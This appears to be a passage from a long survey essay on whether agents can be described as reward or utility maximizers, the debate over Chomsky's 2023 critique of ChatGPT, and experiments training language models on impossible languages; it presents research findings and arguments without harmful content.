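A reward can capture the task if the state includes a memory of the last button pressed. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that button, so LL and RR receive 1 at every step after the first, and LR and RL receive nothing. But an analyst who can add anything to the state after watching the agent will end up including the whole history, and can then find a reward to fit any policy. Whether "it maximizes reward" can be false therefore depends on who chose the description of the state, and when.

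### What a reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem extends beyond the two-state machine. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is the mirror image of the two-state machine, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

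They also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no reward that fitted. The share with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as the button example suggests, since LL and RR differ in every state. But an efficient algorithm either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

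*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can make every policy in a set optimal, and no others. Each state must have a menu of permitted actions, and the set must consist of all the policies that choose from those menus. To permit both LL and RR, the menus must include both buttons in both states, which also permits LR and RL. Similarly, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

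The axioms mentioned in the previous section come from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is older than the 2021 paper, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories. Four of their axioms are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and any preference that satisfies them corresponds to a utility, which assigns a number to each history. These four axioms already make the hypothesis trivially true, because the agent can be rewarded at each step with the change in the utility of its history so far. That reward may require a memory of everything that has happened.

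A fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible. When a preference satisfies all five, the utility of a first step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The first step can shrink the difference in utility between two continuations, or remove it, but cannot reverse it. The button task needs a reversal. After left in red, left in green is better, and after right in red, right in green is better. Bowling and colleagues show that Abel's mirror-image task violates the same axiom.

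Other goals violate the classical axioms. A delivery firm might want the fastest routes whose average fuel use stays within a budget. Choosing a single route, it would reject a fast one that exceeds the budget in favor of a slower one that doesn't. But if a coin flip will decide between the chosen route and one that uses very little fuel, the firm may prefer the fast route. This breaks independence, the axiom that mixing each of two options with a third in the same proportion must not change which is preferable.

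These theorems are about goals, which Bowling and colleagues deliberately separate from the behaviour that pursues them. They therefore don't count the well-known inconsistencies in human choice against the hypothesis. This is reasonable when a designer is stating what she wants. But when the hypothesis is applied to a person under observation, its defenders can attribute any choice that seems to contradict it to poor pursuit of a consistent goal.

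### The same argument about utility

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued over a parallel claim about maximizing expected utility. An agent maximizes expected utility if it chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that an agent will waste things it values if it does otherwise. For example, if an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple, it ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies. Some people inferred that a very capable AI would avoid such losses and therefore maximize expected utility, and so would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

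Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does after each complete history and 0 to anything else, the creature maximizes it perfectly, yet few people would say it has goals. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily wasted her money, since she may have wanted the trip. So the theorems cannot show by themselves that a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense. That requires a further premise about what the system cares about, which might come from how people trained it.

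Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks coherence still matters. Even if it excludes no behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely. It also applies to a system's actual preferences, not only to those an observer could attribute to it. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can invent a utility function that these choices maximize. But if the program actually values both money and gym access, and weighs them inconsistently between offers, it has a reason to change, and its later behaviour may differ.

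This gives the claim content by appealing to facts inside the system. The claim then applies only to systems that have something like preferences and some way to revise them. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument gives reason to think goal-directed AI is somewhat more likely, but it doesn't repair the inference Shah attacked.

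*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument technically sound, but discusses when an observer should model something as a utility maximizer. An observer should never model the twitching creature this way, because its utility function is as long as the list of its twitches. However, "it is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps predict the program's moves in positions nobody has seen before.

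### Tests that could fail

An observer can infer a simple reward from an agent's behavior in some environments, then use it to predict the agent's behavior in others. This is Meehl's test of a reinforcer, applied across environments instead of responses.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an experimenter who can rebuild an agent's maze. In the original maze, the agent takes the shortest path to square *x* from wherever it starts. This behavior fits two possibilities: only *x* is rewarding, or square *y* is also rewarding, but less so. With new walls, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven, so *y* must have some reward, and the distances indicate how much. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could design any environment would need surprisingly few to recover the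 reward as precisely as she liked, apart from its units and zero point. In their simulations with a single maze, where the best square was worth 10, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5.

No experiment can rule out a zero reward, because any behavior maximizes it, but experiments can rule out every other reward. Suppose a mouse with a free choice takes cheese over nuts, nuts over a marble, and the marble over cheese. If it is maximizing a fixed reward for reaching these objects, cheese must be worth at least as much as nuts, nuts at least as much as the marble, and the marble at least as much as cheese. All three are then worth the same, and the reward explains none of the choices. The claim that the mouse maximizes a fixed reward for these objects and is not simply indifferent is therefore false. A defender could reply that the mouse was hungrier on one occasion,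 which is fair if hunger was part of the state from the start.

The observer must also choose one reward beforehand. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards that fit the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new environment. A failed prediction is evidence against the chosen reward, but not necessarily against the agent having a stable task. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

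Amin and Singh also assume that the agent never makes a mistake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, relax this assumption for agents that randomize in a known way, and show that behaviour in sufficiently different environments still determines the reward up to a constant. Inferring the reward is harder when nobody knows how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, observe that one can split behaviour into a reward and a planning method that turns the reward into actions. An agent that maximizes a reward $R$ behaves exactly like one that minimizes $-R$. A testable hypothesis must therefore specify the planning method along with the reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach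 to language models playing games, estimating both what they value and how imperfectly they plan.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several recent proposals replace the yes-or-no claim with a score. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, and scores a policy by how much more likely the more goal-directed one is to produce it.

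*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a given utility function predicts an agent's actions. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, the method considers the most random policy that reaches it. The score is how much better the most predictive of these policies does than guessing all actions equally often. Using natural logarithms, an agent with two options scores about 0.37 if it takes the better one nine times in ten, 0.69 if it always takes it, and 0 if it tosses a coin.

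This rules out the zero reward. If every outcome has the same utility, the most random policy is pure guessing, so any agent scores 0. But a reward written to match a policy predicts that policy perfectly and gets the highest possible score. An agent that always takes the worse option also scores 0.69, since its choices are just as predictable from the utility function. The measure is informative only if someone has chosen the utility function on other grounds.

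*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on which goals the analyst tries. But once the analyst has fixed a goal and a set of new environments, the agent's behaviour determines whether the prediction succeeds, and another analyst can check it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) moves towards this kind of test by altering an agent's environment, giving it tasks with several goals, and examining its internal representations as well as its actions.

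Some predictions about language models have succeeded. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. Researchers fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each domain, and these functions predicted held-back choices with 94% accuracy on average and 89% in the worst case. They could not have been this accurate if the models' preferences were often circular. But the held-back choices were questions of the same form, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cautions that a utility function can summarize choices without identifying what inside the system produces them. A harder test is whether the fitted utilities also predict what a model does when it is not choosing between described outcomes, and there the first study reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

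## Chomsky's 2023 essay against ChatGPT

Chomsky has long held that statistical models of language only summarize what a system does, without identifying the cause. At a 2011 symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Steven Pinker asked him about the success of such models. Chomsky said there had been some successes and a lot of failures. He added that researchers had adopted a notion of success new in the history of science, because they counted a model as successful for "approximating unanalyzed data".

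He illustrated the point with physics in a 2012 interview, which Piantadosi (2024) quotes at length in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Chomsky imagined a university replacing its physicists with a huge computer and feeding it endless videotapes of what was happening outside the window. He granted that the computer would predict the next events much better than the physicists ever could, but said that nobody would gain the kind of understanding that science aims at.

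### Norvig's reply

Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, answered Chomsky's 2011 remarks in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he turned to probabilities. He agreed that engineering success is not the measure of science, but he considered it evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right.

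Norvig's spelling example shows how a model can be accurate without giving insight. The rule "I before E except after C" is short and memorable, but it is right only about 75% of the time in a corpus of a trillion words. Dropping the exception raises this to 79%, because words like "science" and "society" outnumber words like "receive". A large table of letter sequences could be far more accurate, but Norvig conceded that it would give no concise idea of how English spelling works.

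Norvig also considered a court where every judge shakes hands with every other. With $n$ judges there are $n(n-1)/2$ handshakes, because each judge shakes $n-1$ hands and each handshake involves two judges. A table of the totals for courts of up to nine judges gives the same answers as the formula. If Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would give 45, but the table would have no entry. Chomsky's criticism was in effect that statistical models are such tables. Norvig thought people could learn a good deal from a model too large to read by studying where it succeeds and fails and how it improves with more data.

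Norvig was less fair about Chomsky's attitude to evidence. He wrote that Chomsky excludes what people actually say from linguistics, but in the passage Norvig quotes from Chomsky's 1965 book, Chomsky accepts that observed use may provide evidence and denies only that it is the subject matter of linguistics.

### What the essay claims

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, took the argument to readers of the New York Times. Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull was a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. Their essay makes at least five separate claims about ChatGPT and similar programs:

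1. They can describe and predict but not explain, because they cannot say what is not the case or what could not be the case.
2. They may well misread sentences such as "John is too stubborn to talk to".
3. They learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily.
4. They need vast amounts of data, whereas a child learns a grammar from very little.
5. They cannot take a reasoned moral position.

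Researchers have tested the claim about impossible languages by training models on invented languages, and the claim about data by training models on small amounts of text. Whether the other three claims hold depends more on what Chomsky and his colleagues were criticizing.

If Chomsky and his coauthors were criticizing language models as engineering, they were predicting what such programs would fail to do. They allowed that the programs help with coding and with finding rhymes, but said they had "ineradicable defects", so a later program without those defects would count against the essay. If they were criticizing language models as science, they meant that such a program is not a theory of language, and better answers from it would not show otherwise. They also claimed that these programs are not intelligent even when their answers are right.

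The essay often moves from one of these criticisms to another without argument. For example, it says that because the programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax, they may misread the sentence about John. But most English speakers can't explain those rules either, and they understand the sentence. The essay itself says that children develop a grammar unconsciously and that linguists then work to write it down. So a program's inability to state a rule is no reason to expect it to misread a sentence.

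### "Anything goes"

In 1959 Chomsky argued that Skinner's account of conversation explained nothing because it could accommodate any remark. The 2023 essay makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, describing it as "unlimited" in what it can learn and so unable to distinguish the possible from the impossible. Chomsky had already made this point to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in an exchange Piantadosi also quotes, when he said that nobody could go to a physics conference with a theory that covers every known and unknown law of nature in two words, "Anything goes".

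Skinner, however, could name a stimulus for "Dutch" only after the viewer had spoken, whereas a language model assigns a probability to "Dutch", "Tilted" and every other continuation beforehand. If it gives "Tilted" only 1% and the viewer says "Tilted", it has made a large error. The charge of vacuity does not apply to a trained model, because it makes such a prediction for every word and anyone can check how wrong it was.

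The charge has more force against the *learning procedure*, if someone offers it as a theory of how people acquire language. A procedure that learned every language equally easily could not explain why human languages have some forms and not others. But this objection applies only if the procedure does learn them all equally easily. Piantadosi points out that a simple three-layer network can in principle approximate any computable function, yet it predicts text badly. Learners with the same theoretical limits can therefore differ greatly in what they learn easily, and this inductive bias could help explain the forms languages take.

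The essay assumes that the programs have such a bias. It predicts that they will misread the sentence about John by extending one particular analogy, which a learner with no preference among generalizations would have no reason to choose. The essay also objects that a machine can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, but people have believed both.

### Is John too stubborn to talk to?

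"John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" means that John won't talk to Bill, but "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people can't talk to John. Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program might misread the second sentence by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". Because "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the program would conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

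They did not report trying the sentence on ChatGPT. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried it that month and reported in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that the program seemed to interpret it correctly from context. Piantadosi also wrote that the models of the time got it right. The prediction therefore failed almost at once, although the essay had said only that programs "may well" make the mistake.

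One correct answer isn't strong evidence of grammatical knowledge, because Chomsky had used this sentence in print since the 1980s and ChatGPT's training text may have included discussions of it. Better evidence comes from research on a wider range of sentences with a *gap*, a missing phrase that takes its meaning from elsewhere in the sentence. In "What did Mary read?", "what" supplies the missing object of "read", much as "John" supplies the missing object in the stubborn sentence. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite a 2025 study in which Sasha Boguraev and colleagues intervened on the internal activity of language models and found shared structure across several English constructions with gaps, which a model that had only memorized the meaning of one famous sentence would not show.

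Explaining a sentence is a different task from understanding it. In 2025 Elliot Murphy and colleagues tested models on questions about grammar. One prompt used an invented word, "glart", that could refer to a group of alien creatures or to the action of pleasing. The model had to say whether a string of five words, each either "glarts" or "glart", was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both language researchers, weren't sure how to answer because the prompt doesn't specify whether the verb takes an object or who pleases whom.

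They gave the prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. It gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended, and added that the answer could change if the verb assigned its subject and object differently from English "please", as Spanish "me gusta" does compared with "I like". This response analyzes the grammar explicitly and states what would follow if the facts were different, which the essay said such programs could not do.

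This is still only one prompt, which Futrell and Mahowald chose partly because it was odd, and they warn against judging models this way. They also note that a model may use one system to answer questions about grammar and another to write ordinary sentences. So Claude's answer is evidence that a model can analyse grammar, but it doesn't show that the analysis describes how the model produces English.

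### Explanation and mathematical proof

The essay uses a falling apple to distinguish explanation from description and prediction. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also includes the claim that any such object would fall, and a cause, such as gravity, without which the apple would not have fallen. According to the essay, machine learning never proposes causes or laws of this kind.

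Models could write such sentences about apples in 2023, but physics textbooks are full of them, so a model may have repeated an explanation without working it out. New results are a better test, and models have now produced many in mathematics.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When ordinary space rotates about a vertical axis through the origin, most points move, but the axis and the horizontal plane through the origin each stay on themselves. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, a well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space.

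Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The essay said the "deepest flaw" of these programs is that they cannot say what is not the case, or what could and could not be the case. The counterexample shows that a general statement about operators is false and that an operator without the property can exist. Another AI-generated proof, which OpenAI released in November 2026, establishes an impossibility. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes the proof, which shows that the number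 of steps needed to multiply two large $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers grows as about $n^{2.25}$, and that no method can improve on that rate. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, so the result also meets at least the "improbable" part of the essay's demand for "improbable but insightful things".

It is less obvious whether a proof counts as an explanation. Gravity causes an apple to fall, but nothing similarly causes an operator to lack an invariant subspace. If explanation always requires a cause, no mathematical proof is an explanation, even one written by a human. Chomsky and his colleagues probably didn't mean this, since they praise grammar as a system of logical principles.

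A broader idea of explanation fits mathematics better. On this view, a good explanation shows why something holds and what would change if the conditions changed. Only some proofs do this. If nine judges all shake hands with each other once, one can prove that there are 36 handshakes by listing every pair, or by noting that each judge shakes eight hands and that this counts every handshake twice. Both proofs are correct, but only the second shows why the total is 36 and works for a court of any size. Similarly, a counterexample proves a general claim false without necessarily showing which extra condition would make it true. A proof checker guarantees that the steps of a proof are valid, but not that they explain the result.

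The new mathematics therefore refutes the claim about this "deepest flaw", if the claim is read as a prediction about engineering. Later models from Anthropic and OpenAI have established what is possible and what is impossible in cases where no text contained the answer. The new mathematics doesn't refute the claim that a language model fails to explain language, because a linguist given a model that interprets every English sentence correctly still has to find out how it does so.

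Developers now train leading models extensively with rewards as well as on text prediction, so the proofs do not show what pretraining could achieve alone. The essay's claims were about ChatGPT, which had already received reward training by 2023, and about "machine learning" in general. This weakens a possible defense of the essay, that its claims were only about pretraining.

Chomsky and colleagues made their strongest claim when they called successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience". They accept the force of gravity as an explanation of why apples fall. But as Piantadosi notes, Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold rather than others. Every explanation leaves something unexplained, and a theory that leaves a lot unexplained can still be good science.

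### The conversation about Mars

The essay supports its moral claim with a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there. The program summarized arguments on both sides. When he asked for its own view, it answered that it had no personal perspective, and later that it had no moral beliefs. The essay calls this "moral indifference born of unintelligence" and compares it to the defence of just following orders.

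But the essay also gives another explanation for the program's behaviour. In 2016, internet users fed offensive material to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, which then produced racist and misogynistic posts. According to the essay, ChatGPT's programmers prevented a repeat by restricting what the program could contribute to controversial discussions. If they did, its refusal to take sides on the Mars question reflects the restriction and is little evidence of whether it could have argued for a position. Watumull would have learned more by giving ChatGPT a moral principle, asking what followed from it, and then changing the case to see whether the answer changed for a relevant reason.

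The essay's complaint about engineering is more reasonable. A program that answers freely will sometimes produce things its makers find unacceptable, and a heavily restricted one will be bland, so developers have to balance the two problems. The conversation proves very little about minds, because a program's statements about whether it has moral beliefs are not good evidence either way.

### Piantadosi's claim of refutation

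Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, claims that language models refute *generative linguistics*, the tradition Chomsky founded, which describes a language by the rules that generate its sentences. Chomsky had dismissed the models as engineering, saying we could learn no more about language from them than from a bulldozer. Piantadosi replies that a trained model is a scientific theory of language.

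He explains this with a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance $r$ or with the square of distance. The physicist writes both possibilities into one equation:

$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^{2}}$$

If doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, the best value of $\alpha$ is 0, which gives the inverse-square law. If doubling the distance only halves the force, the best value is 1. In this case, fitting a parameter to data is the same as choosing between theories. Piantadosi argues that pretraining does this with billions of parameters and an immense space of possible theories.

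The analogy supports part of Piantadosi's case by showing that "mere" statistical fitting can select a theory. But the physicist knows what $\alpha$ means, while nobody knows what most of a language model's parameters mean. Piantadosi admits that finding out takes further scientific work, and compares the field to medicine when doctors knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why.

His argument about learning is stronger. Generative linguists had often claimed that nobody could learn a grammar from examples without innate constraints specific to language. Language models learned to produce grammatical sentences even though developers built none of the proposed constraints into them. This is a counterexample to claims that such learning is impossible in principle. It doesn't show that children learn the same way, especially since the models were trained on far more language than children hear.

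Piantadosi also complains that generative linguists seldom turn their theories into programs that others can test. SyntaxGym, a collection of standard tests, checks whether models handle constructions that linguists consider important. When he wrote, a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%, and he knew of no one who had entered a generative theory. This is a fair criticism of how linguists work, but a theory may be true even if nobody has programmed it.

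### Replies from linguists

The linguist Roni Katzir answered in 2023 with an example that ChatGPT got wrong. English speakers accept "the film that Ann loved and that Tom hated", where both clauses have a gap for the film, but reject "the film that Ann loved and that Tom hated the book", where only the first clause does. When asked to choose between two longer sentences that differed in this way, ChatGPT chose the unacceptable one. Katzir and colleagues had found the same weakness in four other models.

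Katzir argued that children learn the rule from the amount of language they hear, so a model that needs far more text to learn it has a different inductive bias and is a poor theory of human learners. He did not predict that later models would fail too, so better products don't refute his argument. Only experiments that give models a realistic amount of language could refute it. Piantadosi replied that a few bad sentences can't decide between theories unless the rival theories also run as programs. This is a better reply to the example than to the argument about data.

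Katzir added that languages share features that language models don't explain, such as a limit on the meanings of words like "every" and "most". To check whether most boys smoke, one needs to look only at boys. No known language seems to have a word of this type that would make the sentence mean "there are more boys than smokers", which would require counting smokers who aren't boys, although the idea is easy to understand. Katzir took such patterns as evidence of innate structure. Piantadosi replied that more general principles could produce many of them, and that linguists should compare these explanations before calling the patterns innate.

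Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argued that language models reveal as much about human language as aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly. They also held that a theory must give explanations people can interpret. They added that judging whether a model matches human ability first requires an account of that ability, which generative linguistics supplies. This last point is convincing. SyntaxGym's tests, for example, come from constructions that linguists had described. The aeroplane comparison proves less than they wanted, because engineers who build wings may learn nothing about feathers but do learn about lift, which birds also need.

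Kodner and colleagues also argued from mathematical results about learning that a practical learner must favour some languages over others, because, as far as they know, every algorithm that can learn all computable languages requires an unrealistic amount of time and data. They then asked what the biases of a successful small model would be, "if not some form of the Universal Grammar", the innate knowledge of language that Chomsky attributes to children.

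This goes too far, because if any bias counts as Universal Grammar, no successful learner could count against it, and the theory would fit any result, as Skinner's concept of reinforcement did. Piantadosi answers that the question is whether the biases are specific to language and have the form that Chomsky's school proposed. Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1975, when he wrote that no rational person denies innate structure and that the dispute is about its character (quoted in King 2024, *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*). King concludes that models have little bearing on the dispute about people, because people learn from much less language and connect it to what they see and touch.

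The argument has continued among linguists. According to Ramchand (2025), the linguist Cristiano Chesi wants generative grammarians to state their theories precisely enough to compare them with language models on a standard set of data. This would address Piantadosi's complaint without accepting his conclusion. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, doubts that a lack of rigour caused the field's troubles and instead blames its limited social ambitions.

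### Are the models only string statistics?

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a position between Piantadosi and his critics. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, argued that models have learned nontrivial grammar and that linguists should study them. Their article drew 25 commentaries, and in their 2026 reply they identified a mistake they found in many of them, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. The argument runs as follows:

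1. A language is a system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models learn from the statistics of strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics cannot characterize a language.
4. So language models do not model language.

Chomsky's 1957 argument was about much simpler models, which predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words. Norvig illustrates their limits with "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment". The verb must agree with "she", however many times the speaker repeats "ever". A model that uses only the previous five words can't choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles" once enough repetitions separate the verb from "she". Norvig accepts this criticism, but it applies to models with a fixed window, not to all probabilistic models.

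Chomsky had also argued that statistics couldn't distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because English speakers had never encountered either. Norvig tested this claim by training a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, before the sentence became famous. The model gave the grammatical order about 10,000 times the probability of the reverse.

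Futrell and Mahowald say the error is to infer that a model can represent only strings because it learns from strings. Children learn from sounds, but nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular model has learned more than word sequences.

One such experiment tests how networks learn to form questions. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner that relies on word order might move the first, producing "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models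 learned the rule based on sentence structure. What a network learns thus depends on its training objective as well as its training data.

Other researchers look for structure inside trained models. If changing a pattern of activity changes how the model handles a construction, that is better evidence that the pattern matters than a correct answer is. But a sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there. Futrell and Mahowald report that models represent hierarchical structure of the kind linguists describe, but acknowledge that the models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalize as people do.

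Roitblat, who had accused the reward-is-enough hypothesis of circularity, disagrees. *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (Roitblat, 2024) holds that people know exactly how language models work, and that the models contain only relations between stimuli and responses, much as Skinner imagined. But knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell us what the trained network computes, so researchers have to intervene on the network to find out. Roitblat also calls the adjustments made in pretraining "reinforcement", although no consequence follows anything the model does at that stage.

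He is more persuasive when he warns admirers of the models against giving empty explanations of their own. If "reasoning" means only a high score on tests of reasoning, it can't explain the score. The same applies to "understanding", and Chomsky made a similar point about "reinforcing". Researchers can give "reasoning" and "understanding" more content by finding a process inside a model that produces correct answers and predicting what will happen when they disrupt it.

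Futrell and Mahowald don't think that models replace linguistic theory, which in their view still gives the best account of how people judge new sentences. But they think the models' success favours the researchers who expected a general learner to find structure in patterns of use. If experiments showed that a network had developed the formal machinery of generative grammar by itself, they would call it a striking victory for generative linguistics. They reject the idea that a model must fail to learn impossible languages before researchers can learn anything from it. They think it is more informative to study how difficult different languages are for a model to learn, because this reveals its inductive bias.

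## Experiments on impossible languages and on learning from little text

In 2023 Chomsky and his co-authors claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. As evidence they linked to one experiment, from Mitchell and Bowers's *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). An impossible language is an invented one with rules, such as counting word positions, that linguists believe people can't learn in the normal way. Researchers have since trained models on many more such languages. The results provide evidence about the models' inductive bias, which is part of what a learner contributes to learning. Chomsky accused Skinner in 1959 of neglecting that contribution.

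### Altering English by a rule

The experimenter takes a large body of real text and alters every sentence according to a rule. The experimenter then trains two identical models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the altered text. If the second model learns more slowly or ends up predicting its text less well, the models' design may be biased against the rule.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) applied three kinds of rules to English. The table shows one of their sentences under a rule of each kind. The table uses whole words for simplicity, although the model they trained splits "bookshelf" into three tokens.

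| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy bookshelf |
| Shuffle: put the first, third and fifth words before the second, fourth and sixth | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Reverse: insert a marker, R, at a random place and reverse everything after it | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Move a marker: remove the verb's ending and put S, for singular, four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

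The position of a randomly placed R is unpredictable, so text that contains one is harder to predict than plain English. Kallini and colleagues therefore compared the reversed text with English that had R in the same places but nothing reversed. Their baseline for the moved marker was a marker placed directly after the verb.

The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on:

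$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. A model that assigned 1/2 to one correct token and 1/8 to the next would have a perplexity of 4 over the two.

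### The first two experiments

Mitchell and Bowers used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. They trained it on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether it predicted a singular or plural verb correctly. It was right 79.3% of the time, both on ordinary English and when they reversed everything after a marker in each sentence.

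They also tried inserting 23 copies of a random word. "The dog barks" became "The dog", a marker, "bark" 23 times, and then "barks", so the network had to count the copies and still keep track of the singular subject. Accuracy was 73.2%. In a third version, they swapped every word after the marker for another from a scrambled dictionary, and accuracy was 75.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each version had only a few training runs. The standard error for the repeated words was 4.6 percentage points, so the six-point drop could be real.

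Kallini and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it practical to train from scratch many times. They trained it five times on each version of the BabyLM corpus, and English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Perplexity was highest for sentences shuffled at random, followed by sentences shuffled in a fixed order that depended on their length. Shuffling within small groups of words did less harm. Perplexity for reversed text was much closer to its baseline, and moving the verb marker made very little difference.

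Perplexity averages over every token, so it could hide a problem with one marker. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured how well each model predicted the marker itself. Predictions were best when the marker came directly after the verb, less good when it came four tokens later, and worst when it came four words later. The models still learned to predict it in all three places, so GPT-2 can learn a counting rule, but less well than a rule closer to English.

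### Tests in other languages

English might be unusual, so two groups repeated the experiment in other languages. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences into twelve languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. Eight of their nine rules for altering the text scrambled word order, and the ninth reversed the whole sentence. In eleven of the languages, the real version had lower average perplexity than every altered version at every stage they checked. In Italian, swapping neighbouring words gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference wasn't significant. In some languages, including French and Portuguese, the advantage of the real version shrank or lost significance later in training.

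Yang and colleagues also found no clean boundary between all the real languages and all the altered ones. For example, the models had more trouble with real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than with English shuffled in groups of three words.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a different result with the same kind of model. They used nine languages and six rules, and the real language had the lower average perplexity over training in 28 of the 54 comparisons. If the model had no preference, one would expect about 27, and a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur about 89% of the time (p = 0.892).

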